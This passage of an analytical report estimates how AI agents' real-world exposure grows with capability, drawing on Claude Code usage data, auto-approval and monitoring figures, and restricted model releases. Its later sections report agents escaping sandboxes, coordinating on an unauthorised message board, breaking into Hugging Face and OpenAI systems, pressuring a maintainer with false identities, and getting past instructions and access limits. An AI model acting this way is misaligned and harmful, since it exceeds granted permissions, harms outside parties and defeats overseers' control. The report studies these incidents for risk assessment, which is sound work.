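The 99.9th percentile rose steadily and did not jump when new models came out. Anthropic reasons that if users had given each model as much autonomy as it could handle, every release would have produced a sharp rise. It concludes that existing models could already handle more autonomy than they exercised, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". It attributes the steady rise to users trusting the tool more and trying more ambitious tasks, and to improvements in the product.

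Steady growth is good evidence that users did not respond to new models immediately, but it does not rule out a delayed response. If users need weeks to find out what a new model can do, the gradual rises after several releases would overlap and look like one smooth trend. A better model might also finish a given job sooner, which would hide part of any move to longer jobs.

Data from outside Anthropic look less smooth. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code records from companies that buy Jellyfish's analytics, and it reports the longest turns separately for each model. With Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile of turn length stayed around 70 to 100 minutes. With its successor, Opus 4.7, it rose above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90 by late April. The lasting effect of the release looks small, and the early jump may have come from people trying the new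 model on unusually long jobs before going back to their normal work.

The levels in the two studies are not comparable because Jellyfish counts idle time within a turn. One of its agents ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish. Such waiting lengthens a turn but adds hardly any exposure.

Anthropic warns against treating the gap between METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, and its own 99.9th-percentile turn length, about 42 minutes, as a sign that autonomy lags capability. The horizon is measured in human working time, so an agent that did five hours of human work in 42 minutes would be using its whole horizon. Direct evidence of a lag would come from giving an older model more autonomy and checking whether its results held up. Anthropic's staff intervened less often as Claude Code succeeded at more of their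 hardest tasks, but the models were also improving over those months.

If there is an overhang, exposure could keep growing even if capability stopped improving. Suppose users of a model currently allow 45-minute turns but would eventually be comfortable with 90, and they close a tenth of the remaining gap each month. After six months they would allow 66 minutes, even without a new model. An analyst who assumed exposure would stay constant because no new model was due would underestimate it by almost a third.

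### From approving actions to interrupting them

Claude Code's users also grant more autonomy as they gain experience. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 per cent of sessions ran with full auto-approval, meaning Claude never had to ask before acting. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 per cent of turns for users with around 10 sessions to about 9 per cent for more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

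Interrupting works well on an agent that has spent ten minutes going in the wrong direction, but it comes too late for a command that deletes a database in a second, which an approval step could have blocked. Users most often interrupted for reasons that had little to do with danger: to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent) and to stop Claude when it was slow, hanging or doing too much (17 per cent). More frequent interruptions therefore make up for only part of the protection lost with fewer approvals.

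Users seem to do much of their checking after an agent's turn is over. *SWE-chat* (2026), a Stanford collection of almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers, found that users pushed back in half of all turns. This pushback included corrections, failure reports and interruptions. Checking after a turn can catch bad code before anyone releases it, but it can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

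*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) examined whether developers who grant more autonomy compensate by checking more carefully, and found no sign that they do. Developers who granted more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often in 48 of 77 combinations of activity and type of action, with modest correlations between 0.16 and 0.43. Autonomy was not significantly linked to the use of safeguards in any of the 110 combinations of activity and safeguard. The data are self-reported, but they weaken the case that experienced users replace approvals with equally good supervision.

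Experienced users auto-approve more often, so an average over all users also depends on how many of them are new. Suppose half of all sessions come from new users, who auto-approve 20 per cent of them, and half from experienced users, who auto-approve 40 per cent. The overall rate is 30 per cent. If an influx of new users then doubles the total number of sessions, experienced users account for only a quarter, and the overall rate drops to 25 per cent although nobody has become more cautious. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and Anthropic offers this as one reason why the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Rapid growth could also have kept the median turn length flat while individual users allowed longer turns.

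### Tools that act on the world

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) studied what agents can reach, an aspect of exposure that turn length and approval rates do not measure. The study collected 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. All use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside software. Developers package the tools in small programs called MCP servers, which users install. A language model sorted the tools into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Human checkers agreed with the model's label 81 per cent of the time.

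Over the 16 months, action tools grew from 27 to 65 per cent of all tool use. For servers published by registered companies, the share rose from 21 to 71 per cent. Tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer accounted for much of the growth.

Stein could not see how often agents called a tool, so he measured use by counting downloads from two public software registries, which had data for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. Each download counts as one use of every tool on the server. A browser server with 15 tools for clicking and typing and 5 for reading would have three-quarters of its use counted as action, even if the agent only read pages. Downloads also depend on how people set up their machines. An agent that its owner rebuilds on a new virtual machine every night could produce 30 downloads a month, while one that runs all day on the same computer produces one. Stein cautions that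 the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

The data may overstate the trend because MCP was new. It appeared in November 2024, the first month of the data, and monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. The starting figure of 27 per cent therefore describes a small group of early adopters with few servers to choose from. Coding agents could already edit files and run commands with built-in tools, which the study does not cover, so part of the rise may come from agents switching to MCP for the same tasks.

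Two details suggest that demand did change. General-purpose servers, such as those that control a browser, rose from 41 to 50 per cent of downloads, although they remained at about 21 per cent of all published servers. Stein recorded the tools on each server only once, in October 2025 or, for newer servers, February 2026. If a server started with reading tools and added action tools later, Stein counted the action tools from the beginning, which makes the early share too high and the rise too small.

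The evidence of a move towards higher stakes is weaker. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, a 34-fold increase. But the number of public tools of every kind grew 36-fold over the same period, so the increase in payment servers may only reflect that overall growth.

### Approval prompts and a new default

By the summer of 2026, many Claude Code users had largely stopped using approval as a check. In August, Anthropic reported that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. A high rate alone does not prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97 per cent of requests if only 3 per cent were bad. Anthropic notes that the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposed, and takes the difference as a sign that they approve permission prompts out of habit. That comparison is only suggestive, because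 people reject plans for many reasons besides danger. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands, is better evidence that approval is often a weak check.

In Anthropic's June figures, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses all permission prompts. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. The bypass figure is not directly comparable with the 20 to 40 per cent of sessions on full auto-approval in the earlier study, because the earlier figures are broken down by users' experience and a session can run without manual approval for reasons other than starting in bypass mode.

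On 14 August, auto mode, in which an AI classifier approves actions in place of the user, became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had set a different default kept it, and business customers on the Enterprise plan still had to opt in. For everyone who had left the settings alone, a product decision ended human approval of individual actions, without any new model. This fits Feng and colleagues' argument that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has. In October, Anthropic announced that the same default would extend to most of its other Claude apps.

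Exposure went up if only human review counts, because actions that once waited for a person now go ahead without one, but it may have gone down if the classifier's checks count too. At the miss rates in the tester study (86 per cent for people, 11 per cent for the classifier), a harmful action would be about one-eighth as likely to get past the classifier as past a person. An agent in auto mode would have to take about eight times as many equally risky actions to cancel out that reduction. Anthropic says that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed code changes), which suggests a much smaller increase in activity.

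Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode at the time, so the gap may partly reflect differences in their work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if one mode triggered more flags than the other, a comparison of risk across all sessions could look quite different.

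### A rough exposure elasticity

The records allow a first estimate of the exposure elasticity. If exposure and capability both grow exponentially, the elasticity equals the number of times exposure doubled divided by the number of times capability doubled over the same period.

The longest Claude Code turns lengthened from 25 to 45 minutes in about 100 days, a 1.8-fold rise, or 0.85 doublings. METR estimated in January 2026 that the time horizon doubles every 89 days if the trend is measured from 2024, and every 131 days if it is measured from 2023. At those rates, the horizon doubled between 0.76 and 1.12 times in 100 days. Dividing 0.85 by these numbers gives an elasticity of turn length with respect to time horizon between about 0.75 and 1.1.

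Anthropic's models give a similar result. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports a time horizon of about an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 roughly a year later. That is three doublings at about 120 days each, which gives an elasticity of about 1.

For the median turn, the elasticity is close to zero. If it had been 1, a median of 45 seconds would have grown to between 76 and 98 seconds in 100 days, but the observed range was 40 to 55 seconds.

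The same calculation gives very different answers for other measures:

| Measure of exposure | Period | Growth | Elasticity to time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9th-percentile turn | Late September 2025 to early January 2026 | 1.8-fold | 0.75 to 1.1 |
| 99.9th-percentile turn, including the later decline | Late September 2025 to mid-February 2026 | 1.7-fold | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Median turn | Late 2025 to early 2026 | No trend | About 0 |
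| Users with a rule that skips shell prompts | Five weeks around June 2026 | 1.1-fold | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Action tools as a share of MCP downloads | November 2024 to February 2026 | 2.4-fold | 0.25 to 0.35 |
| All MCP downloads | January 2025 to February 2026 | 175-fold | 1.7 to 2.5 |

The second row assumes that Anthropic's figure of 42 minutes describes mid-February. Six more weeks of data reduce the estimate by more than a third, which shows that an estimate from a 100-day window is unreliable. The share of users with a permissive rule counts anyone who has ever written one and kept using the product, so it tends to rise as users stay longer, regardless of changes in the models. The action-tool share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so its elasticity must shrink as it approaches that limit. Total downloads mostly reflect the spread of a new protocol.

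The right measure depends on the harm. For a harm that needs hours of uninterrupted work, such as a long intrusion into a company's network, the relevant measure is the length of the longest turns, and an elasticity near 1 is a reasonable starting point. For a harm that takes a single command, the number of unreviewed actions matters more than the length of turns, and the closest available substitute for that number is running time per turn. If the ten longest turns in every thousand had each gained 20 minutes, as in the earlier example, running time per turn would have grown by 27 per cent, which gives an elasticity of 0.3 to 0.45. The true figure could be lower, because the average turn is longer than the median, or higher, if the very longest turns gained far more than 20 minutes.

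All of these elasticities refer to the time horizon, not to the probability of success in a risk product. Except for the download total, they also describe a single deployment or user. Anthropic's user base doubled in about six weeks, so its total exposure grew much faster than exposure per user.

### Why the estimate is not causal

An elasticity of 1 for the longest turns does not mean that doubling the time horizon would by itself double their length, because four other things changed over the same months.

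Users gained experience, and experienced users auto-approve twice as often as new ones. Someone who started in September and reached 750 sessions by January would probably have granted more autonomy even if Anthropic had released nothing in between.

People also began using agents for different work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent, while the share spent operating software, such as deploying it or running data pipelines, rose from 14 to 21 per cent. The estimated value of the average task rose by 27 per cent. Operating software can affect live systems, so exposure may have grown because each action had higher stakes, as well as because turns became longer.

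The same study shows how much such differences can distort a simple comparison. A typical prompt from a novice set off about five actions by Claude, and one from an expert about 12, or 2.4 times as many. After controlling for the type of work, task value, month, occupation and model family, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with only 9 per cent more actions, which compounds to about 41 per cent from novice to expert. Most of the raw gap was therefore associated with other differences between the sessions. The elasticity for the longest turns has no such controls, and adding them might shrink it just as much.

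Selection also makes these records harder to interpret. The people using Claude Code in February differed from those using it in September, and the holidays may have brought in hobby projects on which users were happy to let the agent run. The records also cover only interactive sessions. Anthropic says non-interactive use, such as scheduled jobs that start without a person present, is a substantial share of activity. If users moved their longest jobs there, the longest interactive turns would become shorter while total exposure grew.

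Product changes are the hardest to account for, because capability may have caused some of them. Anthropic presents auto mode partly as a way to leave models built for long-running work, such as Claude Opus 5, running for hours. The classifier that replaced the human reviewer is also an AI system, and the company is unlikely to have made it the default if it had performed badly. An analyst estimating the effect of a better model in an unchanged product should remove the effect of the new default, but a forecaster estimating how much exposure a more capable model will have should include it, since better models seem to be one reason companies redesign their products.

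### Data that would separate the causes

In the cleanest test, a company would randomly assign users to an old or a new model and, separately, to a product with or without approval prompts. Comparing the four groups would show the effect of the model, the effect of the prompts, and whether a better model matters more when nobody has to approve its actions. Users should not know which model they have, because a new name alone might make them more trusting. The company would need to record how long the turns were, how many actions ran without review, and what each of those actions could affect. The test would still miss product changes that a better model leads the company to make later.

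The August change of default comes closest to such a test. The default changed for Pro, Max and Team users on 14 August, while Enterprise customers had to opt in, at least at first. If the two groups had followed similar trends before then, and unreviewed actions rose only in the first group afterward, the new default would be the likely reason. Anthropic has the records to make this comparison but has not published it.

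To measure the effect of a new model, the company could follow the same users for some weeks before and after its release. This would remove the influence of newcomers but not of users' growing experience, so the company would also need to compare users who switched on the first day with similar users who switched later.

Separating autonomy from task choice requires a measure of how hard each task is. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR had a language model read records of agents' work and estimate how long a person would have needed to do it. On average, the model's estimates were within a factor of two to three of 34 estimates made by staff. An error that large would be serious for one session, but if random, it would largely average out over thousands. A bias would remain, however, if a new model wrote longer documents and the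 judging model mistook length for difficulty. METR guards against this by instructing the judging model to estimate the time needed to reach a design, excluding the time to write up everything the agent produced.

Independent researchers can already study some agent usage records with public data. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines two collections, for a total of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, dated September 2024 to April 2026. The sessions include users' prompts and the agents' actions, and span enough time to compare the months before and after several model releases. They come from developers who published their logs and may be less cautious than a bank's engineers.

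Public data are more useful for studying ordinary turns than the longest ones. *SWE-chat* contains about 229,000 user prompts. If each prompt starts one turn, only about 229 turns are above the 99.9th percentile. Dividing them among several models and months would leave a few dozen in each group at most. Studying the longest turns, where the estimated elasticity is highest, requires the companies' own records.

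## Surveys and companies' reports on their own staff

AI companies also publish figures on how much of their own research they hand over to agents. Many estimates of loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, place the risk inside these companies. Agents there may edit the code that trains and monitors later models, and some run on models the public can't yet use.

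### Work that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's AI research and development on a scale devised by the research institute Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, AI plays no part in a task at AL0 and does large portions of it under close human direction at AL3. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and at AL5 it works with no human involvement. Claude led under 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August, when more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5.

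Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. The company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Slack messages are also an uneven record, because staff may write more about an agent's impressive results than about the hours they spent correcting it, and may not mention routine delegation at all.

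The index mixes capability with delegation, because a task reaches AL4 only if Claude can do most of it and someone lets it do so. The 26 per cent could have come from better models, researchers giving existing models more freedom, or a shift towards work that suits agents.

The size of the rise is also hard to interpret, because the index counts the tasks in which Claude's share of the work passes a threshold. Suppose Claude did 70 per cent of the steps in every task in February and 80 per cent in August, and the raters set the threshold for "most of the task" at 75 per cent. The share of work that Claude led would jump from zero to 100 per cent, although the amount it did grew by only a seventh. An analyst who treated the actual rise as a 26-fold increase in exposure would get an elasticity to time horizon of about 3, if the horizon doubled every 3.6 to four months, but that figure would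 depend heavily on where the raters set the threshold.

### Tasks that OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI measures the share of research tasks that its agents complete on their own. Between March and October 2026, that share doubled to 46 per cent for tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, and rose from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks estimated to take four to eight hours.

In its September update, OpenAI said that an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and that the results excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. If the later figures also exclude such tasks, and four tasks in ten were uncertain, a 46 per cent success rate among the rest would mean that agents succeeded at somewhere between 28 and 68 per cent of all tasks.

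The September update also reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, so the unaided success rate was less than half the overall rate. The unaided rate is usually the better guide to capability for a risk estimate, because an agent attempting something harmful could not count on a researcher to correct its mistakes.

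Success also depends on which tasks researchers delegate. OpenAI says its agents succeed unaided 79 per cent of the time when monitoring training runs, 35 per cent when launching them and 25 per cent when writing code for the systems that run and serve models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, gives a rate of 72 per cent for answering technical questions. If 10 per cent of tasks were monitoring and the rest were writing code for serving systems, agents with these rates would succeed 30 per cent of the time. If monitoring grew to 40 per cent of tasks, the overall rate would rise to 47 per cent with no improvement in the agents.

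Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise in the success rate. Technical help and the monitoring of runs were among the uses that grew most noticeably from January to August, and agents do well at both, which gives the warning some support. But researchers were also delegating more high-level tasks, which probably lowered the success rate, so the changes overall could have made the improvement look larger or smaller than it was. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the success rate for a fixed mix of tasks.

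A mixed measure can lead to double counting. Suppose researchers delegate 1,000 tasks every month, and agents complete 230 of them in March and 460 in October. If an analyst uses the success rate to measure capability and the number of completed tasks to measure exposure, both double and the risk estimate quadruples. But an agent can do harm during a task it fails to finish, so exposure should include all 1,000 tasks, and that number hasn't changed. If success at harmful tasks rose in proportion to success at ordinary ones, risk only doubled.

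### How much work the agents do

Running time is closer to a pure measure of delegation, because it counts work whether or not the agent succeeds. OpenAI defines an agent-workday as eight hours of agent running time. By October, its researchers were each using 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May, and two-thirds of them had four or more agents running at once at peak times.

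An 11-fold rise is about 3.5 doublings. Over the same five months, the time horizon would have doubled 1.25 to 1.4 times, at doubling times of 3.6 to four months. That gives an elasticity of 2.5 to 2.8, far above the estimate of about 1 for the longest Claude Code turns. Both estimates can be right, because a researcher can start more agents without letting any one of them run longer.

Like the Claude Code estimate, this one isn't causal. OpenAI's research organisation also gained computing power and new tools, and its staff were learning to manage several agents at a time. Some of the running time may have been spent waiting, as with the longest Claude Code turns.

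OpenAI also reports that the median researcher's daily spending rose from $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October, and that spending at the 90th percentile rose from about $11,000 to $23,000 (TechRadar, *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*). These amounts use the prices that outside customers pay, so a switch to a more expensive model would raise them even if the agents did no more work. The gap between researchers matters more for risk, because if the heaviest users also check the smallest share of their agents' work, an estimate based on the median researcher would miss most of the exposure.

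| Figure | What it measures | Use in a risk product |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's unaided success rate | Mostly capability, mixed with researchers' choice of tasks | Capability, for a fixed mix of tasks |
| Share of work that Claude leads | Capability and delegation together | Neither factor, unless an analyst can separate the two |
| Agent-workdays per researcher | Delegation | Exposure, after adjusting for permissions and review |
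| Spending per researcher | Delegation and the price of the model | A rough check on exposure |

None of the four records what the agents were permitted to do. A thousand agent-hours spent summarising papers would add as much to the running time as a thousand spent changing a training system.

### Output that outgrows review

Darapaneni and colleagues noted that reviewers with limited time cover a smaller share of the work as agents do more, and OpenAI's running times suggest how large this effect could be. Suppose a researcher there can check one agent-hour of work a day. Her agents ran for about 4 hours a day in May, which left 3 hours unchecked, and about 46 hours a day in October, which left 45 unchecked. The agents' work grew 11-fold but the unchecked part grew about 15-fold, even though she checked as much as before and each additional agent would have seemed a small change.

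Human code review had become the constraint on development at Anthropic by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A queue for review shows that people were still reviewing code. As long as code has to wait for a reviewer, a better coding agent makes the queue longer without putting more unreviewed code into use. Exposure rises when the company shortens the queue by reviewing less or by having another AI do the reviews.

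Anthropic relies on AI for much of its checking. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor examined every action before it took effect. It made more than 1 billion decisions that month and blocked roughly 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. A separate system reads the records afterwards, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and passes about 50 to people. Business Today reports that one to two transcripts per 1,000 are flagged, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. People would then see between one in a million and one in two million transcripts through this channel, although engineers also look at their own agents' work.

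The low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely attempt anything harmful or that the monitor misses most of their harmful actions. To tell which, Anthropic would have to plant harmful actions and count how many the monitor stopped, as it did with the paid testers of Claude Code. Without that number, an analyst can't work out how much exposure remains after monitoring.

OpenAI's September update contains a case in which greater capability led to tighter limits. On 7 August, the company confined its Astra model to higher-security research environments because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the reduction.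 These percentages imply that Astra-class models' share of the total fell from about a quarter to a tenth.

Here the link between capability and exposure is negative, but it concerns only training, not the work that staff delegate to finished models. One week is also a short time to judge a new rule. Extra activity on other models largely offset the restriction on Astra, so total computing power hardly changed, and an analyst would have needed figures for each model to see both changes.

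### Delegation that speeds up capability

Within AI companies, delegating work to agents also raises capability, because the agents help build better models. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this share was very uncertain. On those figures, the models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution.

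An elasticity calculated from AI companies' records overstates how strongly capability raises exposure if delegation caused some of the capability growth. A company that delegates more research this year may have a more capable model next year, and then delegate even more to it. An analyst who forecasts capability from an outside trend and uses an elasticity to estimate exposure would also leave this feedback out of the forecast.

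METR also found that research at Anthropic advanced mainly with AI assistance and not through fully autonomous contributions, which fits the index's finding of no work at AL5. But readers can't check much of the review. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions.

### Asking the people who use agents

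Surveys of staff mostly measure how much people value agents. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount to one question and 30 per cent of its computing power to another. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the company's latest internal model to a mid-career engineer combined with a model from 2024.

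Neither question mentions permissions or review. The answers suggest that a manager who restricted the agents would face strong resistance, which fits the economic argument that a deployer loses more by withholding a permission as the agent becomes more useful. But the respondents work for a company that sells the agents, and they did not actually have to give anything up.

Anthropic's informal Slack polls at least allow a comparison between models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that staff said they were about 12 times as productive with the most capable internal model as without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR called the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company. Staff also weren't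 asked in the polls whether they had given the new model more freedom.

OpenAI's data on users of Codex, its coding agent, come closer to measuring delegation. By May 2026, 25.6 per cent of sampled individual users had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours, and 80.6 per cent had made one that would take more than 30 minutes. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) explains that a model estimated these times and that the sample was 0.1 per cent of individual users who had allowed OpenAI to train on their data. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* says that adoption "grew in tandem with Codex's capabilities", but it attributes those capabilities to both stronger models and new product features.

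The share of users who have made at least one request exceeding eight hours is a poor measure of a trend, because it rises as users make more requests. If one request in 200 exceeds eight hours, a user who makes 10 requests has a 5 per cent chance of having made one that long, and a user who makes 60 has a 26 per cent chance. The share could therefore grow fivefold while the typical request stayed the same.

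Agents in other organisations seem to do much less between checks. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of California, Berkeley, surveyed 306 people who build agents and found that 68 per cent of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. The survey predates the 2026 models, and the 68 per cent figure does not separate agents running on stronger models from those running on weaker ones. It also does not show why the agents stop. If they stop because they get stuck, a better model would take more steps without anyone changing a setting, but if the builders imposed a limit, the number of steps would stay the same until they raised it.

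## Cases of restricted release and unauthorised access

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but kept it off general sale because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Only a consortium of technology companies could use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026) reports that Anthropic had never before published a model card, which describes a model's abilities and risks, for a model it wasn't selling.

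According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), the list of organisations approved to use the model gave priority to companies critical to the internet and to maintainers of open-source software, whose products affect hundreds of millions of people. Far fewer organisations could use the model than if Anthropic had sold it openly, but those that could were using it on unusually important code. Narrower use therefore need not reduce exposure proportionally, as with the firms in Choi's model that deploy less as AI improves.

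### How the limits changed

Access to the Mythos models has since widened, with one interruption. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, as it stood on 17 November 2026, lists an extension of Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. The next model, Mythos 5, then became unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations after the US government lifted export controls. At least one change in access therefore had nothing to do with the developer's own threshold. Security teams and life scientists can now apply to use Mythos 5.2, although it scores 76 per cent on a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 62 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

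The public can use Mythos 5.2 under the name Claude Fable 5.2, with added safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. On a test of scientific research, where those safeguards sometimes intervene, Fable scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3 per cent. The public therefore has nearly the full capability for most purposes. A survey that recorded only whether each model was on general sale would find high exposure for Fable and low exposure for Mythos, even though their level of capability is the same.

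OpenAI similarly limited particular functions of its Astra model. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI planned to release Astra generally but to limit the advanced cyber functions at first to a small group of testers, and then extend them to members of Daybreak Blue, its access scheme for defenders.

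Everyone else gets a model that refuses more often. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent, a factor of 4.8. If Astra's help made an attack more than 4.8 times as likely to succeed as Sol's help did, the risk per request would still have risen. Real attackers also keep trying new tricks, which a fixed set of tests can't capture.

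The limits on Astra may loosen for commercial reasons as well as safety ones. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, and the buyers are the people most likely to want the restricted functions.

In a third case, a company restricted its own staff's access to a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which OpenAI had released only for limited internal use. The model did things that the company had not anticipated in its evaluations, including getting around restrictions on its access. OpenAI paused internal access, retrained the model, and added a monitor that follows a whole run and can stop it. It then restored limited access.

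Observed behaviour triggered this pause, whereas a capability rating triggered the limits on Astra's cyber functions. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and that training them to remember helped keep them within bounds. This is some evidence from real use for the effect that Ying and colleagues produced artificially by removing prohibitions from agents' summaries.

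### Public access and internal access

These cases might suggest that, above some danger threshold, the public's exposure falls as capability rises, while exposure inside the developer keeps rising. For the public, this is roughly right about the dangerous functions, at least for a while. Anthropic and OpenAI both withheld those functions from most customers, then widened access to them or planned to.

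Restricted access is less clearly effective against harm that an agent does on its own initiative. Refusing to help a hacker does little to limit an agent whose user has given it a legitimate job, a long running time and broad permissions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI designed Astra's extra safety work to prevent unauthorised actions by the model as well as misuse by people. That work adds monitoring, but the agent still does the job. If customers give Fable or Astra longer tasks than they gave earlier models, exposure to this kind of harm could keep rising with capability even while cyber access is restricted.

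Evidence for a positive link inside the developer is mixed. OpenAI's staff could use the long-horizon model when nobody else could, but their access fell when the model misbehaved. OpenAI also paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems in July, and did not restart its largest run until 28 August. It now requires automated monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation, and whenever an Astra-class model uses tools for any purpose. OpenAI therefore monitors more capable models more, which tends to reduce exposure.

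Over the same months, agent running time per OpenAI researcher grew 11-fold. Most likely, total running time rose with capability while the unmonitored share fell, but no published figure shows which change was larger. Two companies and a handful of models are also too few to identify a threshold, particularly when each company sets its own.

### Access that nobody granted

Restrictions and permissions control only the exposure that deployers grant. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It ran them in sandboxes (computing environments meant to be isolated) without internet access or contact between agents working on different tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents gained both internet access and contact with each other. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI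 models and datasets, and later took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

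The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a smaller incident in its own work the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge across seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. AISI presents its findings alongside incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported. Anthropic had disclosed that its models entered three organisations' systems.

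Scientific American points out that AISI had deliberately given the agents in its tests internet access, and that they did not escape from their sandbox. An analyst working from a list of permissions would have missed the OpenAI agents' internet access entirely. She would have counted the access AISI gave its agents, but probably rated it too low, since AISI meant them to use it for downloading tools. The same permission created more exposure as capabilities advanced. AISI says that it had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough.

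In one evaluation, OpenAI told its long-horizon model to post its results only on the internal messaging service, while the public instructions for the task asked for them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent about an hour finding a way past the sandbox's restrictions, then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. Much of the difference was persistence, which is partly a matter of propensity, but the model also needed the skill to find a weakness.

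### Adding acquired exposure to an estimate

An exposure factor set from permissions alone leaves out everything an agent might gain for itself. A simple correction is

E = G + q × A

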